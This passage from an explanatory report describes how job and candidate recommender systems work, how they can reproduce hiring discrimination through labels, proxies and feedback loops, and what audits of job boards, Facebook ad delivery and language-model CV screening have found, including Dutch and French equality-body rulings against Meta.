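# Fairness and responsible data management in recommender systems for human resources and hiring

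## What do recruiting recommenders do, and what data do they use?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, using data about both. Recruiting platforms run two kinds. Job recommenders show vacancies to job seekers, and candidate recommenders show or rank people for recruiters or employers. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (2023), a survey, describes the job seeker as the user and vacancies as the items in a job recommender, and the vacancy as the user and people as the items in a candidate recommender. The people recommended rarely see the list or learn where they ranked on it.

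Most employers do not write this software. A vendor builds or sells it, and the employer uses it to fill jobs.

### The hiring funnel

Recruiters picture hiring as a funnel, with stages that narrow a pool of people to a hire. Rieke and Bogen (2018), in *Help Wanted*, a report for the American nonprofit Upturn, divide the funnel into four stages. Employers advertise and look for potential applicants in sourcing, cut the pool to a manageable number in screening, meet those who remain in interviewing, and choose someone and settle the pay in selection. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, also include what happens after the hire, because performance ratings and resignations become data for the next round of sourcing and screening tools.

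Job recommenders act before any application exists. Their influence is easy to underrate because people who never hear of a vacancy don't know they missed it. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Rieke and Bogen quote, calls "not informing people of a job opportunity" a "highly effective barrier" to applying. Candidate recommenders are used in sourcing, when a recruiter looks for people who have not applied, and in screening, when software orders the applications that came in. An average posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to Fabris and colleagues, so the order matters a good deal. Rieke and Bogen observed that hiring tools rarely make the positive decision to hire but often automate rejections. With a ranked list, an applicant in ninetieth place can be rejected without anyone deciding to do so or opening the application.

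### From profile to ranked list

Large recommenders narrow the pool in stages, because the most accurate models are too slow to run on every profile. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in unusual detail, the software behind the company's job search and people search. It is strictly a search engine, since the user types a request, but a recommender needs much the same components. For example, the research prototype *Synapse* (2026) uses the job seeker's CV as the request and searches about 120,000 job postings.

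Recruiting recommenders first parse CVs and vacancies, turning free text into data a program can compare. People who write CVs and people who write vacancies use different words for the same thing, which *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* (Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the semantic gap. Software also has to infer unstated skills, such as "HR administration" from "ran payroll for forty staff". Language models now do much of this. At LinkedIn, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) summarises vacancies and profiles in advance, which cuts the longest prompts in people search from about 1,500 tokens, or word fragments, to about 500. The ranking model then works from a machine-written summary of each person. Borisyuk and colleagues measured no loss of quality from this, though an average over all searches could hide a loss for people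 with unusual careers.

Next comes retrieval, a quick pass over everything the platform holds. A model converts the request and each document (a profile or a vacancy) into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to another list when the two texts mean similar things. LinkedIn's score for request q and document d is

score(q, d) = w₀ · sim(q, d) + w₁ · f₁(q, d) + … + wₙ · fₙ(q, d)

Here sim is the closeness of the two embeddings, each f is another signal, such as how near two people are in the network or how popular a profile is, and each w is a weight learned in training. The system can score up to 1.3 billion documents this way and keeps 1,000, while *Synapse* keeps 25.

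Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of the field, point out that even a perfect ranking model cannot recover a qualified person whom retrieval missed. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026), on matching for staffing firms, warns that embeddings can rank people too low when they describe equivalent skills in different vocabulary, and can fail to find the exact licence that a regulated trade requires. Many systems add keyword search for that reason. They also apply hard filters for location, minimum credentials or the right to work. A careless filter treats a candidate whose profile doesn't mention work authorization as if they lacked it.

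Scoring is slower and more detailed. At LinkedIn, a small language model processes each of the top 250 documents together with the request. It estimates the probability that the document is relevant and the probability of each action the user might take, such as clicking, applying or dismissing in job search. LinkedIn trained this model to reproduce the outputs of larger "teacher" models. One teacher learned relevance from grades that a language model acting as judge assigned under the company's written policy, and another learned from logs of user actions. At peak hours the system saves computing power by scoring about 130 documents per request instead of 250, so whether this model scores a profile can depend on the time of day.

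In the last step, the system adjusts the probabilities, combines them into one order and applies business rules, and the user sees the result. Compared with its predecessor, the new system raised NDCG, a standard measure of whether the good matches sit near the top, by 7.73% in job search, and it cut the rate of poor matches in the first ten results by almost 47%. Those are large gains in relevance as LinkedIn defines it, but neither figure measures whether anyone got a job.

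Then the user acts, and the platform stores every click, application and dismissal as training data for the next version. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data it next trains on. Rieke and Bogen described an early commercial example at ZipRecruiter, a job board. When an employer gave an applicant a "thumbs up", the software looked for similar job seekers who had not applied and prompted them to do so. If they applied, the employer saw a "great match" badge beside their names. ZipRecruiter said this raised the share of applicants who earned a thumbs up from one in six to one in three. This helps employers, but part of the rise probably came from showing the vacancy less to everybody else. A thumbs up also records only a recruiter's first impression, which the badge may have influenced.

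### Agents

In all of these systems, someone submits a request and a program returns a list. Vendors have begun to sell software agents as well. Zhao and Wei use the term "recruiting agent" only for software that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as search, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. Agents appeal to recruiters because they could save time. *xbench* (2025), a set of tests for agents, estimates that gathering information takes more than half of a recruiter's effort. Its recruiting tasks include finding which companies employ the right sort of people and reconstructing a person's career from a name and a few facts.

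Which candidates a tool finds depends heavily on how well the recruiter states the request. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) presents TalentScout, an agent that questions the recruiter before it searches and then checks each person it finds against the agreed requirement. For one request, TalentScout found 46 people, and a strong general-purpose web agent found five, none of whom were among the 46. The developers chose this single example, but it suggests that whether a candidate is found may depend on which tool the recruiter uses.

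In October 2026 LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2 and said that more than 20,000 companies were using its hiring agents. The product finds candidates, asks applicants screening questions, and combines their answers with their work experience, the employer's applicant records and whether LinkedIn has verified them. It also stores recruiters' preferences. A LinkedIn representative told Computer Weekly in early 2026 that if a recruiter favours a certain level of experience, that preference should carry over into later searches. According to LinkedIn, recruiters are four times as likely to contact people the agent found as people they found by traditional methods, and they interview applicants with a top rating 2.6 times as often as those with a lower one. Both results are unsurprising, because an agent that adapts to a recruiter's taste ought to produce lists the recruiter likes, and a recruiter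 who sees the rating first may simply follow it.

LinkedIn says the recruiter makes the final decision, which fits the research so far. Among the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded, only two let software take consequential steps towards candidates on its own, and none established that software could safely make the final employment decision. In one of the two, a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, a firm randomly assigned applicants, most of them for entry-level service jobs, to an AI voice interviewer or a human one. The AI interviews led to more offers, more job starts and better short-term retention, but human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire.

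### Data and labels

A recruiting recommender uses the text of CVs, profiles and vacancies, inferred skills, logs of behaviour such as searches and clicks, and recruiters' decisions about earlier candidates. Professional networks also have data on who knows whom. Borisyuk and colleagues published figures that show roughly how much each source helps predict clicks on jobs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a job the person clicked above one the person did not, so random guessing gets 0.5. With only the request and the vacancy, their model scored 0.607, and better-chosen training data raised this to 0.616. Adding the member's profile text raised it to 0.640, and adding recent activity, such as the last ten job titles the person had interacted with, raised it to 0.653. Clicks are hard to predict, and even after further tuning the model scored only 0.677.

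They are also only one of the things a model might learn to predict. The recorded outcome a model is trained to predict is called the label, and the choice of label largely determines what counts as "a good match."

| Label | Whose action | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Job seeker or recruiter | Something in the entry drew attention | Whether the person could do the job |
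| Application | Job seeker | Interest, and some hope of success | Whether the person qualifies |
| Thumbs up or shortlisting by a recruiter | Recruiter | The profile looked right | Whether the recruiter judged well |
| Callback or interview | Employer | The person passed screening | How those without a callback would have done |
| Hire | Both sides | Both said yes | Performance, and the merits of everyone else |
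| Length of stay, performance rating | Worker, manager | The worker stayed, or the manager was satisfied | How much was down to pay, commute or the manager's own bias |

None of these measures ability. Offers and hires come closest, but they are few and come months later, while a platform collects clicks by the million. Developers therefore rely on the more plentiful labels. In one weighting that Borisyuk and colleagues tested for the teacher model that predicts behaviour in job search, clicks and applications each received 0.4 of the total weight, dismissals received 0.1, and "shortlist" and "bad fit" received 0.05 each.

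Missing labels cause as much trouble. Zhao and Wei note that a person who didn't apply may never have seen the vacancy, not wanted it, expected to fail, or been unsuited, and the log looks the same in every case. Where employers discriminated, the labels also reflect that discrimination.

Click data is affected by position bias, the tendency of users to look at and choose items at the top of a list. A recruiter with time for ten profiles opens the first ten, whoever they belong to. A model that ignores position will attribute some of the resulting clicks to merit. When LinkedIn's engineers made their compact model account for an item's position, its AUROC for clicks rose from 0.670 to 0.710, a larger gain than the teacher model got from profile text.

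Exposure is the share of user attention that an item or group receives through its positions in rankings. If women hold only the bottom three of the ten places on a recruiter's list, their exposure is well below 30%. The exact share depends on how quickly attention declines from the top of the list to the bottom.

### How jobs differ from films

Methods developed for recommending films, music and products do not transfer cleanly to hiring, because a million people can watch the same film but a vacancy usually has room for one person. Mashayekhi and colleagues conclude that a job recommender should consider the competition, since a vacancy where others have a better chance is a worse suggestion even for someone who would love the work. A system that maximises clicks does not account for competition, so it can send many people to one attractive posting, which burdens the employer and lowers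 every applicant's odds.

A viewer alone decides whether to watch a film, but a job match needs both a candidate who wants the job and an employer who wants the candidate. Zhao and Wei therefore separate the probability that a person is willing to pursue a job from the probability that the person meets its requirements. If the two are combined into a single "match score", a recruiter who sees a low score cannot tell whether the software has estimated a lack of skill or a lack of interest.

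Recruiting recommenders also have little behavioural history for each person, because people leave a job site when they find a job and vacancies disappear once filled. The systems therefore rely on the text of a person's profile or on what similar people did. The behaviour of similar people can be misleading. Rieke and Bogen give the example of a woman who often clicks on management jobs but is shown fewer of them than a comparable man would be, because women the system treats as similar to her click on junior jobs.

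The last difference is that mistakes can do more harm in recruiting. A series of bad job recommendations can alter a career, while a bad film recommendation wastes an evening. Hiring is also subject to laws that forbid discrimination based on certain characteristics, called protected attributes. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal statutes protect older workers and people with disabilities. An employer who skips applicants over 50 because of their age is acting on a protected attribute.

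Software can reach the same result without receiving the attribute itself by using a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that carries information about the attribute. Fabris and colleagues note that names and spoken languages on a CV can point to a migration background. One employer found that distance from work best predicted whether staff would stay, but distance also correlated strongly with race. Rieke and Bogen also describe a company that found its CV-screening model treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as strong signs of success.

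## How can a recommender reproduce inequality?

A recommender trained on records of employees whom a company already considered successful tends to repeat the patterns in those records. The CV-screening model learned to prefer people named Jared this way, without any programmer telling it to. Bias can also come from other sources. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three types, which *Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues, 2022) applies to hiring. Preexisting bias comes from society and reaches the system through its data. Technical bias comes from how the system works, and can make preexisting bias worse. Emergent bias appears only after people start using the system, when its output begins to change what they do.

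Bias here means discrimination that is both systematic and unfair. A difference between two groups' results does not establish bias by itself. Someone has to decide whether the difference is unfair, and the data are less useful for that decision than one might expect.

### Data as a mirror

Stoyanovich and colleagues compare data to a mirror that reflects the world. The reflection may look wrong because the measurements exaggerate some things and understate others, or because the data accurately reflect an unjust world. Both problems can occur together, and we cannot tell from the data alone which applies.

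Suppose an employer's records give a top performance rating to 30% of its male engineers and 20% of its female engineers. Managers may have underrated the women, or the ratings may be accurate and the women may have got worse projects. The records look the same either way, but the remedies differ. If managers underrated the women, a developer has good reason to correct the ratings before training a model on them. If the women got worse projects, the employer needs to change how it assigns projects, because adjusting the ratings would leave the unequal assignments in place.

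A developer therefore has to bring in a belief from outside the data. Average scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admission test, differ between racial groups. A developer who thinks the scores mostly reflect family income and access to coaching will want to correct them or leave them out of screening, while one who thinks they measure academic potential will not. Evidence from outside the data settles part of the question, so Stoyanovich and colleagues go a little far in concluding that nobody can scientifically verify whether preexisting bias is present. Fabris and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers sent employers otherwise identical applications, and employers contacted Black applicants less often than white ones. Callback records from such employers understate the merits of Black applicants, regardless of the developer's other beliefs.

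### How old patterns become "fit"

Fabris and colleagues list more than 20 factors that can bias hiring data against a group. They sort them into institutional practices, individual preferences and blind spots in technology, with stereotypes and proxies underlying all three. The preferences, which include how far people will commute and whether they take time out of work, are often not purely individual, because women's choices on both partly reflect who looks after the children. The table traces six of the factors from their causes to their effects on the recommended list.

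| Cause | Trace in the data | Likely effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women work in different industries | Job titles that cluster by sex | People see more of the sector they are already in |
| Few women and minority workers reach senior posts | No leadership titles on the CV | Matches with junior vacancies only |
| Women do more of the caring at home | Gaps in employment, a small search area | A lower rank, and fewer distant jobs |
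| Some groups face more harassment at work | Short stays with past employers | A lower score from a model that predicts length of stay |
| Contacts follow existing social circles | Few links to people in the industry | Less visibility and fewer referrals |
| Men tend to rate themselves higher than women do | Bolder claims on men's profiles | Men's profiles match more requests |

Occupational segregation harms candidates because recruiters and models both treat earlier experience as strong evidence that someone suits a job. A woman who has run supplies for a hospital may be well able to manage a warehouse. But if the warehouse's earlier managers were nearly all men who had supervised forklift drivers, her CV will match the vacancy less closely than theirs. Her low score mostly measures how closely her career resembles the careers of men, though it looks like an estimate of her ability.

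A career gap can have the same effect. Recruiters have often passed over people with gaps, so a model that learns from callbacks gives a gap a negative weight. The CV may not explain that the applicant was nursing a parent, and the explanation would change the model's score only if it helped to predict callbacks.

According to Fabris and colleagues, most field experiments find discrimination in callbacks against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated jobs. A model trained on callbacks from the whole labour market could learn both patterns and steer women and men towards jobs already dominated by their own sex.

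### The choice of label

A recommender trained on labels that record biased decisions learns the bias even if the developer makes no mistakes. For example, managers tend to get on better with people like themselves, and good personal relations raise performance ratings, so minority employees in a firm with few minority managers may get lower ratings for the same work. A model that predicts those ratings accurately will also reproduce the effect of the managers' preferences.

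Changing the label, the outcome a recommender is trained to predict, can change how it ranks the same candidates. In an invented example, two people apply for a warehouse job. One lives an hour away by bus, and a model estimates that she has a 30% chance of a callback and a 50% chance of staying a year. The other lives nearby, and her estimates are 25% and 70%. The first applicant ranks higher if the system ranks by callbacks, and the second ranks higher if it ranks by length of stay. Where housing is racially segregated, this choice can move a whole group up or down the list. Length of stay also counts against people who left because colleagues harassed them, even though it looks like a neutral business measure.

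Job recommenders face a similar choice, between the jobs a person would like and the jobs that person would probably get. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) compared six algorithms in two field experiments with the French public employment service, France Travail. About 19,000 job seekers took part in 2022 and 31,000 in 2023. Some algorithms ranked vacancies by the job seeker's preferences, some by the chance of being hired, and some by a mixture of the two. If garages rarely hire women, a system trained on hires will learn from those decisions and show few garage jobs to a woman who wants one. A system trained on preferences will show her plenty, but if she habitually clicks on jobs below her level, it will treat those clicks as her preferences. It may also lead her to apply for jobs where she is repeatedly rejected.

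### Proxies that survive the removal of names

Deleting the protected attribute may not make a recommender fair, because other details in a CV can stand in for it. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon abandoned a CV-screening system that had learned from years of mostly male recruitment to mark down terms more common on women's CVs, including the names of women's colleges. The paper also analyses posts on r/jobs, a large Reddit forum, where job seekers described employers inferring age from education and work history, and ethnicity from names. These job seekers were reporting suspicions, but recent experiments show that such inferences are easy to make.

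Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore. They left out names and added only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models could then identify the groups almost perfectly. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when a model finds most of a group's members and wrongly includes few others. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 for ethnicity was 0.97 with all the added details and 0.13 with none, and nearly all of the difference came from the languages.

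Predicting gender required combining several weak clues. Languages alone gave an F1 of 0.47, about the same as guessing. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, then volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Human volunteers did about as well once they had seen all the clues.

When 18 models judged these CVs, those with details typical of Chinese men came top most often, and those suggesting Indian or Malay women tended to come near the bottom. Some details, such as a robotics club, may indicate technical skill as well as sex, but the ranking of the groups stayed much the same for jobs dominated by men and jobs dominated by women. When only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a language. The experiment used deliberately stereotyped details, so it measures how sensitive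 the models are to such details, and the effect in ordinary hiring could be much smaller.

The wording of a CV can also reveal an applicant's gender. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave five language models 30 real German job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 different names, and had the models write a CV for every pair. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still reliably separate the CVs written for women from those written for men, because the models had used slightly different neutral words for the same qualifications. CVs written for Turkish and German names were much harder to tell apart. Many applicants now write their CVs with such tools, which may be adding a proxy for gender that was not there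 before.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five language models on 60 Japanese-format CVs, each under a male and a female name. The models favoured women. Telling them to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name removed nearly all of the effect. Because the two versions of each CV had the same history, the test could not detect differences in how real men and women describe themselves or in their careers. Removing names helps when the name is the main clue to gender, but it helps less as the rest of the CV carries more of the same information. At large scale, some of that information usually remains.

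### Clicks, logins and advertisements

Recommenders can also pick up group patterns from behaviour, as with the woman who sees junior jobs because similar women click on them. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested how much such behaviour contributes, using pairs of profiles on China's four largest job boards that were identical apart from gender and a matching name. The recommendations differed modestly before either profile had clicked on anything or any recruiter had reacted, so the boards must have matched jobs to the declared gender itself, which China does not forbid. After the profiles had applied to their top recommendations over several weeks, the gap had grown only in the amount of stereotypically female content in the advertisements, such as requests for patience or an attractive appearance.

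This suggests that users' own clicks matter less than that example implies, at least over a few weeks. But the fictitious men and women all applied to whatever the system ranked highest. Real men and women may behave differently, which would give the system more to learn from. Zhang and Kuhn also note that earlier users' clicks and callbacks may have trained the content matching, and their design counts any such influence as content.

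A recommender predicts best for frequent users, because they supply most of the training data and have the fullest profiles. Someone who fills in a profile in a hurry, perhaps on a borrowed phone, leaves out skills that a recruiter will search for. Some platforms also rank people by when they last logged in, which favors those with spare time and a good internet connection. Fabris and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a minority job seeker who gets poor suggestions visits less often, so the platform collects less data on people like her and its suggestions for them get worse.

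Advertisements can miss people who are not on the job board. Rieke and Bogen explain that an employer only chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement. The platform decides who does see it, partly by price and partly by how likely each person is to click. If shops compete hard for women's attention, a click from a woman might cost $1.50 and a click from a man $1. A system set to get the most clicks for $300 can buy 200 from women or 300 from men, so it will buy from men for as long as the difference lasts, even though the employer did not ask for this. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) recounts that Lambrecht and Tucker found a similar skew in 2019, when neutrally worded Facebook advertisements for careers in science and technology reached disproportionately many men.

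### A feedback loop, worked through

A list has to put one of two equally suitable candidates above the other, and position bias turns this small difference into a large one because recruiters pay more attention to candidates near the top. Stoyanovich and colleagues class this as technical bias, and suggest shuffling the order or showing that the candidates are tied. The bias becomes emergent when recruiters start to trust the list. They then become part of the feedback loop, because their idea of a good candidate shifts towards what the list has been showing them.

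An illustrative calculation shows how quickly this could add up. Two groups are equally qualified, but past hiring has given one of them 60% of the places on recruiters' lists and the other 40%. The odds for the larger group are 60/40, or 1.5. Let s be its share now and s′ its share after the system has retrained on recruiters' clicks:

s′ / (1 − s′) = (s / (1 − s))^p

The power p describes how clicks change the odds. If each group gets clicks in exact proportion to its places, p is 1. If the larger group also holds most of the top places, and these draw extra clicks, p is above 1. With p = 1.2, one round raises the odds from 1.5 to about 1.63, which increases the larger group's share from 60% to 61.9%.

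| Power p | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60% | 61.9% | 64.2% | 66.8% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

In the first row, the larger group's gains grow each round, and after ten rounds it would have about 92% of the places. No recruiter in the example prefers either group. A head start and extra clicks at the top are enough to cause this growth. Real loops are messier because vacancies close, people leave the platform and recruiters also search elsewhere, so the percentages are not a forecast.

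The problem in the second row may be more common. An engineer who corrects perfectly for position bias brings p down to 1, which stops the gap from growing, but the 60–40 split from past hiring remains. A check that only tests whether the gap is widening would miss it.

### Correcting one link

When p is below 1, as in the last row, the same loop narrows the gap. This could happen if a platform gave the smaller group extra exposure and recruiters responded to its members as they do to other highly ranked candidates.

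Fabris and colleagues illustrate how disadvantages in hiring compound through an invented job seeker, JS, a mother with a migration background who wants hospitality work. Job advertisements do not reach her, her profile is thin, recruiters search for a degree she lacks, and interview software fails to recognise her accent. The few employers who meet her worry about parental leave, and the one that hires her does so through an agency that pays her only the minimum wage. Each step makes the next one worse, but an improvement in one step can also spread to others. A firm that hires more people from a minority may become a better place for them to work, so that they stay longer, reach senior posts and attract other applicants. Fabris and colleagues call this view optimistic, and it depends on later steps not undoing the gain. JS would benefit little from a higher place on a recruiter's list if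 the recruiter still insisted on the degree.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman) offers some evidence that a recommender need not reproduce inequality. It compares two models for choosing whom to interview, using a Fortune 500 firm's records of applicants for professional services jobs. The conventional model picked people who resembled earlier successes. A larger share of its picks would have been hired than under the firm's existing practice, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The other model also gave extra weight to applicants it was uncertain about, so it favoured some of the kinds of people the firm had rarely interviewed. It improved on the firm's practice in both hiring rate and diversity. Interviewing a few such people produces data that can correct a model's mistakes about them, which a conventional model never gets for the people it rejects. The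 comparison was a simulation on past records, and it judged applicants by whether the firm would have hired them, so any prejudice among the firm's interviewers was still part of the target.

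## What have audits of real systems found?

Bias audits examine how far recommenders in use reproduce inequality by testing whether their results differ between protected groups. Vendors seldom let outsiders see their code or data, so most of the public evidence comes from people who submitted inputs to closed systems and recorded the outputs.

### How an outsider tests a closed system

The simplest audits compare applicants who differ in only one attribute. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, some under names common among White Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. The CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. On a platform, the auditor opens two accounts with the same age, education and work history, changes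 only the stated gender or the name, and compares what each account receives. Since everything else matches, the attribute must have caused any systematic difference. Auditors run hundreds or thousands of pairs because a platform may show two identical accounts different lists for unrelated reasons, such as a trial of a new feature.

An auditor can also study real candidates by crawling the rankings in which they appear. The auditor runs the searches a recruiter would run, saves the result pages, and uses regression to estimate whether men rank above women with similar visible profiles. A crawl records how real people are ranked, but it gives weaker evidence about why they rank where they do. If a search engine favours people who logged in recently, and the page doesn't display the login date, the regression may attribute the effect of logins to gender.

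To audit advertising platforms, researchers buy several job advertisements, set the same broad audience for all of them, and read the platform's report on who saw each one. This method can only detect differences in traits that the platform reports, usually age and gender but not ethnicity.

Language models are the easiest systems to access, since anyone can pay to send them CVs, but the cost adds up when an audit needs thousands of queries and has to be repeated whenever the model changes. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs fewer queries. The method trains two stand-in models that both reproduce the answers collected so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. It then queries the real model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, which narrows the range between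 the two gaps. In a test where GPT-4.1-mini matched short biographies to professions, the method needed about 340 queries to estimate the gap in accuracy between groups to within 0.02, compared with about 1,750 for stratified sampling (random sampling within each group).

The true gap in that test was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could hide much of it. The method also needs correct answers to compare against. A biography comes with a known profession, but nobody has a list of which applicants deserved an interview.

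### CV search engines and job boards

In the best-known crawl, now dated, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied the CV search tools that recruiters use on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. For *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, they searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities and collected data on 855,000 candidates. They recorded each candidate's rank, inferred gender from the name, and converted the visible profile into numbers between 0 and 1, covering experience, education, and details such as willingness to relocate and how closely the current job title matched the search.

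Women ranked slightly below men with similar visible profiles. Controlled experiments showed that the three engines did not use gender inferred from names as an input, so the penalty must have come from something else that differed between men's and women's profiles, or from information the researchers could not see. Hiding names would not have changed these engines' rankings, although it might have changed which candidates recruiters clicked on.

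A single crawl also cannot show whether candidates stay in the results over time. On LinkedIn's Talent Search, a tool for recruiters, minority groups have been under-represented in the top results for many queries, and groups have differed in how consistently their members appeared from day to day. This difference in consistency matters because a recruiter who comes back days later to make a shortlist may not find the same people.

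Zhang and Kuhn tested job recommendations with paired profiles of fictitious men and women on four Chinese job boards, and found that the boards matched vacancies to the declared gender. They have published two measures of the gap. An earlier version of the study compared only the jobs that one profile in a pair saw and the other did not. Among those, the women's jobs contained 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female wording, a large difference. The 2025 version compares the jobs recommended to women with those recommended to men within the same industry and occupation. On that measure, the gap in wording is 0.07 standard deviations, and the women's jobs pay 0.2% less and require 0.9% less experience.

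Both results can be right, because an average over the two lists dilutes the part that differs if most of the jobs are the same. The smaller figures, which are modest, are the better guide to how much worse off a female job seeker is overall. The larger one is more informative about what the boards do when they treat a man and a woman differently. Neither result can be generalized to boards in countries that forbid employers to advertise for one sex, since the Chinese boards were free to use gender openly.

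### Job advertisements on Facebook

Outside researchers have tested job advertising more than any other part of recruitment. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black, and those for lumber industry jobs reached one that was 90% male and 72% White.

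A platform may show a job ad to more men than women because more men are qualified, as may be the case for forestry work. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann designed a test to account for this, which MIT Technology Review described in *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). They bought pairs of ads for jobs with identical requirements but different existing workforces. One pair advertised delivery driver jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service, where most are women.

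Facebook showed the Domino's job to more men and the Instacart job to more women, even though the jobs had the same requirements and the researchers had not specified any group. Facebook had also removed demographic targeting for job advertisements in March 2019. Men may spend more time on Facebook than women on a given day, or cost less to reach, but either factor should affect both advertisements equally. The most likely explanation is that the delivery algorithm had learned who usually responds to each kind of advertisement. The researchers ran similar tests on LinkedIn and found no such skew, so a platform can apparently deliver job advertisements without it.

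European tests found larger gaps with a simpler design. *Automated discrimination* describes how the German research group AlgorithmWatch bought job advertisements on both Facebook and Google. On Google, the gap between the advertisement shown most to women and the one shown most to men never exceeded 20 percentage points, and in Germany the truck driving job was the one shown most to women. Google may discriminate less, but the group could not compare the two platforms properly because it had to set a price per click by hand on Google, while Facebook set the bids itself. In Spain, Facebook suspended all the group's advertisements, which shows that outside auditors of advertising depend on the permission of the company they audit.

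The campaign group Global Witness then ran tests on Facebook that led to legal complaints. It reported that in Britain, men were 96% of the people shown an advertisement for a mechanic and women were 95% of those shown one for a nursery nurse. In a later round across six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanics' jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teachers' jobs, according to the British news site Ekklesia. For the Dutch part of the study, the Curaçao Chronicle reported, the group placed nine gender-neutral advertisements that linked to real vacancies on Indeed, and set no targeting beyond adults living in the Netherlands. Women were 97% of those who saw the receptionist's job, and men were 79% of those who saw the chef's.

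Facebook said in its defence that its system is designed to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. More men than women would probably click on a mechanic's job. But if the system predicts interest from gender, a woman who repairs cars will seldom see the vacancy, however much she wants such a job. The Global Witness tests also lacked the matched pairs that Imana and colleagues used, so they cannot separate the algorithm's contribution from differences in who was online or who clicked. They do measure who ultimately saw the advertisements, which is what affects job seekers.

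### What the equality bodies decided

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 it ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated indirectly on grounds of gender, meaning that an apparently neutral practice put one group at a disadvantage. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute first treated showing job advertisements to users as a service that falls under Dutch equal treatment law. It then accepted the test advertisements as enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute.

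The Institute also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract what it found. According to Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, it concluded that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm so that it did not mainly show "typically female professions" to women. The complainants won their case without seeing the algorithm, using nine advertisements and Facebook's own audience figures, although the outcome might have been different if Meta had produced a detailed analysis.

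The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı interviewed Berty Bannor, a jurist at Bureau Clara Wichmann, for its October 2026 article *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Bannor said that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses data including age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which advertisement. The complainants had also found that some age groups saw certain advertisements more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Bannor suspected that ethnicity also plays a part, perhaps through location, but could not check because the test results broke the audience down only by gender and age. Throughout the case, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

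France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently according to their gender, which is a form of indirect sex discrimination. The body gave Meta three months to fix the problem, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It could reject the ruling without an immediate penalty because the Défenseur des droits is not a court, and its decisions do not bind the parties, as its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains. If a company ignores a recommendation, the body can order it to act by a deadline and, if that fails, publish a special report that names it.

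### Language models that screen CVs

Recruiters and vendors now use general-purpose language models to judge applicants, and auditors have applied the paired-CV method to these models at a larger scale than field experiments allow. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies at large American firms. For each vacancy they created four pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. They told the model that it was a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the applicant to a phone screen. A second test on 13 of the models compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs.

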